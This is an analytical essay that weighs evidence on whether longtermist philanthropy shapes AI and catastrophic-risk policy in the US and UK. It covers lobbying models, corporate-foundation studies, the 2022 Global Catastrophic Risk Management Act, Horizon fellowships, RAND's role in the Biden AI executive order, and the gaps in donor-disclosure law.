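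Suppose instead the advocate offers an hour of help for every hour the senator's own staff put in. If the staff still spend 10 hours on catastrophic risk, the office gets 20 hours' worth of work. If the senator responds by moving five more staff hours to the subject, the office gets 30 hours' worth, and other subjects drop from 90 hours to 85. Hall and Deardorff think this sort of matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because an amendment won't advance unless a legislator puts her own time and contacts into it.

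A senator can keep the same opinions while her office's priorities change. The law professor Lawrence Lessig considered this a form of corruption, even though nobody takes a bribe. According to the journalist Matt Yglesias's summary of his view, in a passage on Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators can get help on some issues and not others, so they spend more of their time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. A defender of donor-funded advocacy can answer that this help only works on issues the legislator already cared about, and that without it she would hear mostly from industries that can afford their own lobbyists.

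The model fits think tanks particularly well. Hall and Deardorff point out that many public interest groups have no campaign money or large membership to offer, but legislators still seek them out for their research. If an AI policy group is subsidizing legislators, its staff will concentrate on those already most interested in the subject, and those legislators will then introduce more bills or hold more hearings on it. If the group is persuading legislators, its staff should spend more time with the undecided. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what each legislator was doing on the subject before the group first made contact.

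The same help can also influence government agencies indirectly. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the subsidy model to legislators who challenge agencies' decisions. Such challenges take time and expertise that most legislators lack, so legislators make more of them when a lobbyist supplies both. An agency that wants to avoid an embarrassing investigation may then give more attention to the subject of those challenges.

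### Corporate foundations and American regulators

Critics of donor influence can point to a large body of evidence from business. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied whether gifts from companies' foundations affect what nonprofits tell American regulators, and whether regulators then give the companies more attention. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and discuss those comments when it publishes the final rule. This process leaves a written record, unlike private meetings. The economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the foundations' tax filings. Their sample included 16,008 comments from 892 large companies and 52,488 from 11,002 nonprofits.

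They began with whether a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A drug company tends to give to health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules, so a simple comparison would find a connection even if the gifts had no effect. The economists therefore compared each pair with itself in other years, using this equation:

CC(f,g,t) = β₀ + β₁ × D(f,g,t) + pair effect + year effect + error

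CC is 1 if firm f and grantee g commented on the same rule in year t, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the firm gave to the grantee in that year or the year before. The pair effect controls for constant features of the two organizations, such as a shared interest in health, and the year effect controls for anything that affected everyone that year. β₁ is the remaining change in CC associated with a recent gift.

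In an average year, 0.175% of all possible pairs of organizations commented on the same rule. A recent gift was associated with a 76% increase in that likelihood, or 46% in a stricter analysis that allowed for each organization having unusually active years. In the stricter analysis, gifts made in the year after the comments were not associated with an increase. This timing makes it less likely that the association arose only because both organizations became more interested in a subject at around the same time.

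The economists then used software to compare the wording of the comments, giving extra weight to rare words. Comments by a company and its recent grantee were 4.7% of a standard deviation more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule. They were 6.1% of a standard deviation more alike than comments by the same pair at other times, but this estimate passes only a loose test of statistical significance. On a separate measure of tone, grantees were about as close to their donors as other nonprofits were. The study therefore offers better evidence that gifts lead nonprofits to comment than that gifts change their positions.

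Regulators also seemed to take notice. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation, and agencies that often name commenters cited the company 33% more often. Both results held when the economists accounted for the company's lobbying spending. Across all agencies, however, the effect on citations was much smaller and not always statistically significant.

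Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, which would mean that money changes what recipients say. Or companies may be giving to nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment, which would be a selection effect. The statistics can't fully separate the two, so the economists also look at individual cases. They recount a New York Times report on the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, which had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments that matched the utility's lobbying materials word for word. State regulators cited those comments when they ruled in favour of the utilities. The conference's director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities' position.

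Even if companies fund only groups that sincerely agree with them, regulators can be misled when they don't know about the gifts. An official who sees a company and a charity make the same point may treat the charity's comment as independent confirmation. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wanted to keep the company "in the background" to protect the credibility of information from groups it funded.

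Most corporate giving probably isn't politically motivated. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of it may be, which was still two and a half times as much as companies' political action committees gave to candidates.

In principle, the method would work for longtermist donors. A researcher could collect the comments that AI policy groups have filed and check whether the comments moved closer to a funder's published views after a grant. But there are few funders, many grants last several years, and some groups have had the same main funder since they opened, so there would be few periods without a grant for comparison.

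The findings apply less well to longtermist donors. A utility gains money from a favourable rule, while most longtermist donors gain none when a government stockpiles respirators. Donors who own shares in AI companies are an exception. Companies also benefit from allies who seem to have opposing interests, but people already expect a think tank on AI risk to agree with donors who worry about that risk. There was also weak evidence that research and policy groups, the kind that longtermists mostly fund, responded less to corporate gifts than other nonprofits did.

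If a funder chooses five groups because they share an opinion, and all five answer a government consultation, an official may mistake their answers for five independent opinions.

A more basic limit is that *Hall of Mirrors* covers only what regulators do after proposing a rule, when the subject is already on their agenda. Critics of longtermist philanthropy are mainly concerned with how subjects get onto the agenda.

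### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

The 2022 Act is a good case for testing the charge because it was largely about agenda-setting. Senators Gary Peters, the Democratic chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. The committee approved it by voice vote on 3 August, and Senators John Cornyn and Maggie Hassan became cosponsors three days later. Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat, introduced a version in the House. Congress then included a slightly altered version in the annual defence bill, which became law that December.

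The committee's version, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes section by section, required the president to do the following:

- set up a committee of senior officials from across the government within 90 days
- report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risks within a year, and again every ten years
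- report on whether plans to keep the government running would survive such events
- prepare a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, which the Department of Homeland Security would test in a national exercise

The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to have no effect on direct spending, though it did not estimate what the work would cost departments. Legislators have few reasons to oppose a bill that mainly requires officials to assess risks and make plans. A little advocacy may have been enough to pass it, so its passage is weak evidence that its backers had great power.

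#### Who advocated it and who paid them

At least one advocacy organization, the Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk, hired professional lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists both the Senate and House bills as subjects of its lobbying. One of the lobbyists, Natalie Enclade, had run a preparedness programme at the Federal Emergency Management Agency and had worked on temporary assignment at the Senate committee that handled the bill. Another, Andy Keiser, had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee.

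Rogers also campaigned for the bill in public. He and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and former under secretary of the Army, wrote an article in the defence publication Breaking Defense urging Congress to pass the bill that year. They said few items on the agenda deserved higher priority. The article's biographical note lists both men's former offices but no client or funder. Keiser used to work for Rogers, so some contact between the lobbying and the article is plausible, but that isn't evidence that the Action Fund arranged or paid for the article.

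The Action Fund is probably linked to longtermist money through Jared Brown. *Jared Brown*, his biographical page at the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes him as president of the "Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk" and director of American and international policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large risks. The lobbying record gives the words in the fund's name in a different order, but the two names very likely refer to the same organization.

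The Future of Life Institute gets its operating budget from a large endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021, without conditions. Jaan Tallinn sits on its board, and the institute says no other donor has a role in its decisions. It also says it is not affiliated with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,186,000 for AI research that the institute was funding, then five grants for general support up to 2020, worth $726,000 in total. Those grants helped sustain the institute in its early years, before Buterin's gift.

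None of this shows who paid the Action Fund. American lobbying reports list the client, the subject and the fee, but they usually don't have to name the client's donors. The institute may have paid, since the two organizations apparently shared a senior figure, but the money may also have come from someone else.

Some of the bill's other supporters had different funders. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, backed the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. In September 2024, nearly two years after the bill became law, the Future of Life Institute gave the federation $1.5 million to study AI and global risk (FAS 2024). A critic who cited the grant and the endorsement without their dates could wrongly suggest that the grant led to the endorsement.

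#### What COVID-19 contributed

The bill's sponsors gave a simpler explanation for it. In the press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Portman said the pandemic had revealed deadly risks for which the country was not prepared. Carson and Rogers made the same point and also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Kingdon's terms, COVID-19 had made officials recognize the problem and probably opened the policy window.

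The pandemic explains less about the bill's contents. A Congress reacting only to COVID-19 might have written a law about pandemics, but the bill grouped disease with AI, supervolcanoes, solar flares and asteroids, a broad category that somebody had to supply. It also used the term "existential risk", which is common in longtermist writing.

The idea for the bill need not have come from a lobbyist. The committee's report drew its case for the bill from two sources, the Global Challenges Foundation and the National Intelligence Council. Open Philanthropy had once listed the foundation, a Swedish organization, among the few groups working on global catastrophic risks in general. The council produces long-range forecasts for American intelligence, and its 2021 forecast discussed existential risks, with runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as examples. Government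 analysts were therefore using the category at least a year before Portman and Peters introduced their bill. The analysts may have taken it from researchers whom longtermists had funded, but showing that would require a separate investigation into how they wrote the forecast.

#### The missing causal link

Nobody has documented how Portman and Peters came to introduce the bill. The lobbying report cites the bill by its Senate number, which a bill gets only when it is introduced, so it shows that the Action Fund worked on the bill after that point but not whether it was involved earlier. Advocates may have proposed the bill to the senators' staff months before, or the staff may have written it themselves and welcomed help afterwards.

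The second possibility is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, which fits the known facts fairly well. The sponsors led the committee responsible for emergency preparedness, so they were natural allies. The advocates had expertise that a busy congressional office lacks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which hired Brown to help with its policy outreach, said he had come to catastrophic risk from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and knew emergency management and homeland security well. But these facts would also fit a bill that advocates had thought of first, or one that would have passed in the same form without them.

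Early drafts and emails between the senators' staff and outside groups could settle much of this. If an advocate had proposed the interagency committee and the ten-year reports in a memo before either office had shown any interest, and donors had paid for that memo, the case for donor influence would be strong. If the staff had written the first draft themselves and the lobbyists had only gathered cosponsors, donors would deserve credit or blame for, at most, the bill's progress. Interviews with the people who put the text into the defence bill would also help, since many proposals compete for a place in it each year.

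On present evidence, advocates probably helped the bill along, and some of them probably had longtermist funding. But the evidence doesn't show that donors put catastrophic risk on Congress's agenda, because a pandemic, two well-placed senators and the government's own intelligence analysts had also drawn attention to it.

Donors' involvement is easier to document for the period after the Act passed. Founders Pledge gave $550,000 to Global Shield, which held a meeting in September 2024 about carrying out the Act. Members of Congress attended, along with representatives of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and RAND. Laws that require reports can fade from attention once their sponsors leave Congress, as Portman did in January 2023. A donor who pays people to keep asking about a law may therefore affect a government's priorities even if the donor had no part in passing it. To show that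 this happened, a researcher would need to find work that officials did because Global Shield pressed for it, and would not have done under the law alone.

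## Donor-funded staff and advisers in government

Grant records and the funded programmes' own publicity show that longtermist donors have paid for people to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and the think tanks that advise them. Politico's investigations in 2023 identified many of the offices but did not show a funder telling anyone what to write. However, a funder may not need to give instructions if the people it helps into government already share its view of which risks matter most.

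### Who pays, who chooses and who supervises

Outsiders come to work in the American and British governments by several routes:

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the person | Who directs the work | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American congressional fellowship | Outside organization | The organization admits fellows, and the office picks among them | The legislator or committee | House or Senate conduct rules |
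| Assignment under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency, home employer or both | The agency, with the home employer's consent | The agency | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
| British secondment | Department, home employer or both | The department, with the home employer's consent | The department | Civil Service Code |
| British special adviser | Government | The minister, with the prime minister's approval | The minister | Code of Conduct for Special Advisers |
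| British expert adviser | Government, or nobody | Ministers or officials | The department or a committee chair | Declarations of interests |

A fellow whom a congressional office doesn't have to pay is attractive because the office's own staff is small. As late as October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Most staff who cover AI also cover several other subjects, so a fellow who knows the field can be very useful, but few colleagues can check the fellow's advice.

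House ethics guidance bars offices from giving fellows duties that would benefit the sponsoring organization, other than by adding to the fellow's own knowledge. Senate rules require anyone who works in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year while paid by an outside source to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, normally for up to two years at a time. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch and a few named legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but doesn't mention the offices of members of Congress. Fellows in those offices work under House and Senate rules. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked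 nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* nevertheless treat the Act as the legal basis for fellowships in Congress too.

All these rules deal mainly with money. They bar an official on loan from a university from helping to award it a contract, but they usually allow an official on loan from a think tank to work on a subject that the think tank's donor cares about, as long as neither the official nor the think tank would gain financially. A stricter rule would be hard to apply because agencies borrow experts for their past work on the subject.

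### Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find posts in Washington. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that CSET had found it risky to hire technical experts with no policy experience, and that few programmes trained them. Open Philanthropy incubated a trial fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit.

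Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policy-making works. They then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 a year, and junior fellows earned $70,000. A later Horizon advertisement offered from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

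Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for many donors, so these entries don't identify the original donors.

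#### What Politico reported

Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, published his investigation of the fellowships in October 2023. As Lazzaro summarizes it, he found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three closest partners in it, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

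The salaries and postings are documented. Bordelon also reported that critics feared the network would divert Congress from rules on present harms, but that is an inference about what the fellows did. To support it, a critic would need to show that an office dropped or weakened such a rule because of a fellow's advice.

Lazzaro went further and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". The word "covertly" is hard to accept for the fellowship, because Open Philanthropy published a page listing fellows' names, backgrounds and placements. But someone who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had to know to look for that page.

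The Washington Examiner later found two fellows whose published profiles mentioned limits on advanced chip exports to China, a policy that many effective altruists support. One had worked on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many legislators who worry about China want export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow.

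#### Horizon's reply

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host organization decides what a fellow works on. It also said it does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", and that Horizon turns away donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. He gave examples of work that had little to do with AI catastrophe. One fellow helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others studied technology infrastructure in Africa and fairness in AI tools.

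Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. The objection is strongest for fellows who come from AI companies, especially if they hope to return. Zwetsloot answers that some former employees are among the companies' sharper critics. Stretton's description fits the funding less well, because Open Philanthropy was not an AI company. However, it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

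Effective altruists were divided. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accused Politico of a history of bad faith but also thought the movement should discuss its funders' strategy of seeking influence inside AI companies.

#### The programme in 2026

Horizon kept growing after the investigations. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and says the 2026 class would add 35, the most so far. Horizon also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which, according to Opportunity Desk, places people with relevant experience in executive branch offices working on AI security. Applications for the regular 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship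 and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Horizon lists the White House and the Pentagon among its fellows' placements. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has criticized effective altruism for "sanctimonious rhetoric", Forlini reports.

### Whether earlier fellowships answer the objection

Defenders of Horizon point out that outside organizations have paid for staff in government for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and also places them in agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has hosted more than 395 AAAS fellows since 2000. Open Philanthropy's list of early fellows included one at the Brookings Institution who had been an AAAS fellow at the NSF.

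This precedent is a good answer to the objection that outside pay is improper in itself, but not to the concern that Horizon's fellows share an outlook. AAAS takes scientists from many disciplines, and agencies generally pay for the fellows they host. Many scientific societies choose and pay for their own congressional fellows within the AAAS programme, so a bias in one society's choices would affect only a few offices. Horizon, by contrast, selects all its fellows itself, concentrates on two technologies that longtermists consider especially dangerous, and began with money from one longtermist funder.

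Fellows can share an outlook even if nobody selects for it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a fellowship, and 100 of them think AI catastrophe should be a top priority for government. Forty of those 100 apply, because they hear about the fellowship from friends and care about the subject. Only 60 of the other 900 apply. If Horizon then picks 20 fellows at random from the 100 applicants, about eight will hold the view, compared with about two if it picked at random from everyone qualified.

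These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. An effective altruist jobs board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Host offices could correct the imbalance by choosing fellows with other views. They could also make it worse, because the offices most worried about AI have the strongest reason to ask for an AI expert.

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that Horizon does not serve one party, but it is weak evidence of what the fellows think about catastrophic risk, since legislators in both parties worry about AI. There is little evidence about the fellows' own opinions. A source close to Horizon who had socialized with fellows told the newspaper that they disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some fellows have published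 essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. These examples show that the fellows don't all think alike, but a large majority could still lean the same way.

Researchers could measure the tilt by surveying Horizon applicants anonymously before the training begins and putting the same questions to AAAS fellows and to AI experts who applied to neither programme. They could survey the Horizon fellows again a year later to see whether the fellowship had changed their minds.

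Horizon's funders say it fills a gap. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* notes that under 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge offers these findings, which are based on a handful of interviews, as evidence of success. If the findings are right, they also support part of the critics' case, because they mean donors' money has changed who works in government.

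Horizon is a substantial addition to older programmes. It has 35 fellows for 2026, while the AAAS group that works on AI in Congress has six, chosen from more than 230 candidates in 2025, according to Wood (2025). *Where They're Serving* reports that TechCongress, another fellowship, placed 15 technologists in congressional offices in 2026. The comparison is rough, since some Horizon fellows go to agencies or think tanks and TechCongress fellows cover subjects besides AI.

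The programmes also have financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to AAAS, $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AAAS's first group of AI fellows. AAAS has since made the AI fellowship a regular programme, which Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *Career Development* calls the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. AAAS is therefore not a clear example of a fellowship without interested donors on AI.

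Funders do not seem to choose placements, which answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy sent particular people to particular senators. But by paying for AI and biotechnology fellows, a funder decides which subjects the free staff will cover. A senator who would welcome an expert on housing or workplace injuries can't get one from Horizon.

### A White House assignment at public expense

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised the Biden White House on AI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected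 nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work. Open Philanthropy had contributed earlier by funding the think tank where both men had worked.

Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Moskovitz had invested in the company in early 2021, around the time Matheny entered the White House. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy for the benefit of "their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White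 House staff". He added that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

The records document Buchanan's terms of employment but do not show that Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy asked for export controls. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its account is better evidence of a selection effect, because Matheny hired from a think tank that one donor had made possible. Without that donor, Matheny might have recruited Buchanan from an ordinary university post, or the White House might have hired neither man.

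### RAND and President Biden's executive order

In 2022 Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organization that works mainly for the American government. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained models using computing power above a very high threshold, and to share the results of safety tests.

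That December, Bordelon reported that RAND researchers had been important in preparing these requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Citing the same report, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* adds that Matheny and a senior colleague, Jeff Alstott, were well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the White House before joining RAND.

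Most of the money came in a single gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* describes a further $2.5 million, which Matheny assigned to a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. A gift on these terms gives the funder less say over individual projects and makes the choice of recipient more important, since the funder is relying on one man's judgement.

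RAND's involvement in the order is well supported. The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. It is less clear what RAND's work changed in the text. Officials must have largely finished the order by the time Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million that month, so that gift probably did not pay for the analysis behind it, though an earlier Open Philanthropy grant to RAND, in April, could have.

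An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, that helping an administration draft its own priorities would be technical assistance, but that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" and had therefore become an "influence operation". If officials had already wanted reporting rules and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND's help didn't change their minds. The case that RAND shaped the government's priorities is much stronger if it proposed the rules before officials had thought of them. Early drafts and the White House's requests to RAND would show which happened.

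RAND did not treat its role as improper. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said its purpose was to research critical topics and then share the findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Think tanks normally do this. Open Philanthropy's money was a small part of RAND's total budget, but it could still have been a large part of what RAND spent on AI policy.

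Other people had also brought similar ideas to the White House. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a licensing system, and in July leading AI companies had promised the administration that they would test their models before release. Matheny and Alstott had White House contacts from their time in government, so they did not need a grant to get a hearing. Open Philanthropy's money more plausibly paid for staff and time to work out detailed proposals. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

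### The House Science Committee's letter

In the same week as the RAND story, leaders of the House Science Committee questioned how the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would fund research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led a letter on 14 December asking about funding methods and oversight. The legislators complained that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had not been improved by criticism from outside experts.

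The worry about shared outlooks also applies to research. If a few funders support most of a field, the people best qualified to review a grant application may share the applicant's funders. The legislators asked how NIST would choose recipients, so their letter is not evidence that the agency had chosen badly.

Two months earlier, Politico had listed the same committee among the workplaces of fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Having such a fellow evidently did not stop its leaders from criticizing the field Open Philanthropy funded. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

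### Britain: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Sunak's advisers

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people and groups with ties to effective altruism had gained influence over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Sunak was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Spiked's opinion article *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the charge more bluntly, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that money from Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had bought respectability for fringe ideas.

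Sunak's best-known outside advisers on AI do not fit the American pattern of donor-paid staff. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit, had both made their careers in technology investment. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, so his appointment raised an ordinary question about financial interests. He had also warned publicly about the race to build superhuman AI two months before the government appointed him in June 2023, so it could easily have known his views when it chose him.

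Donors had closer financial ties to the organizations that worked with the taskforce. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, one of the taskforce's first partners. But a partnership on technical research doesn't show who persuaded Sunak to hold a summit. ChatGPT had made AI a major topic of public discussion, and prominent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May. Some of the signatories didn't need longtermist money to get ministers' attention.

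The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has a clearer link to both donors and government. It advises British officials on AI, biological threats and how the state manages extreme risks. Its 2021 report *Future Proof*, co-written by Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, proposed a chief risk officer for the government. Proposals in a public report are easier to compare with later policy than advice given in private briefings, but a match would not show that officials had taken them from the report.

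The centre describes itself as an independent think tank. Sunak's government could also answer that the summit did not ignore present harms, since the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed there covered bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. This weakens the claim that longtermists had captured the agenda, though the declaration doesn't show how officials divided their time or money.

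The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government pays for the institute's core staff and work, so it no longer depends on the advisers who helped to start it. Clifford later wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, which urged Britain to build more computing capacity and adopt AI faster. A critic who expected Sunak's advisers to use their influence to warn of catastrophe would not have predicted those recommendations.

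## What funders and advocates disclose

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, publishes most of its grants, usually within a few months. US tax law would let some of this information appear much later or without the donor's name. But neither the law nor Coefficient's policy ensures that an official who reads a policy paper will learn who paid for it. Critics who say disclosure is poor therefore have a weak case against Coefficient's grant records, but a stronger one against the advice its grants pay for.

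### Four kinds of disclosure

Funders and advocates can disclose four different things:

- that a grant exists
- how large it is and what it is for
- who the original donor was, if the money came through an intermediary
- the funding tie itself, at the moment an official or reader receives the advice

An organization can publish every grant it receives without the people it advises knowing who funds it. Suppose a think tank lists a £500,000 grant from a foundation on its website in March, and in June one of its researchers briefs a minister's office on laboratory safety. An official with twenty minutes to prepare probably won't look for the grant. Open Philanthropy's web page about the Horizon fellows was also useful only to people who looked for it.

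Coefficient Giving lets its grantees decide whether to name it as a funder in published papers. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, it tells them they may list it in whatever way is normal in their field, but "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too". Many academic journals require authors to name their funders anyway, but a think tank writing a briefing for officials usually has no such rule to follow.

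### What the law requires

The main rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union leave different gaps:

| Rule | What becomes public | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| US private foundation tax return | Every grant, with recipient, amount and purpose, and the foundation's own large contributors | Where the recipient sends the money next |
| US public charity tax return | Grants of more than $5,000 to American organizations | The charity's donors |
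| US 501(c)(4) tax return | The same grants | The group's donors |
| US lobbying report | Client, subjects, lobbyists and fee | The client's donors, unless they help direct the lobbying |
| US House witness statement | Related federal and foreign-government money, and posts such as directorships | Private donors |
| UK register of consultant lobbyists | Consultants' paying clients | Lobbying by an organization's own staff |
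| UK register of all-party groups | Outside benefits worth more than £1,500 a year from one source | In some cases, the donors behind the body that runs the group's office |
| EU Transparency Register | For non-commercial groups, contributors who give over €10,000 and over 10% of the budget | Smaller contributors, and donors behind an intermediary |

#### American charities and donor-advised funds

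The private foundation rule, which covers Good Ventures, is the most thorough of these disclosure rules, but disclosure can be slow. With the usual extension, a foundation that makes a grant in January 2025 can wait until November 2026, 22 months later, to file the return that reports it.

A sister organization set up as a 501(c)(4) can lobby much more freely than a charity. Since 2020 these groups haven't had to give their donors' names even to the IRS, though they must keep records of them. Public charities still report large donors to the IRS, which keeps the names confidential. When a public charity makes a grant abroad, its return generally lists the recipient's region but not its name, so a grant to a British think tank may be hard to identify.

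A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. The charity's tax return lists the grants but doesn't show which account each one came from.

Much of Coefficient Giving's money can reach grantees through other organizations. Its *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff generally doesn't pay grants. It recommends them to a related charity, to Good Ventures, or to outside bodies such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which do their own legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approves are eventually funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. A tax return that names the Silicon Valley Community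 Foundation therefore identifies the legal donor, but probably not the people who chose the grantee.

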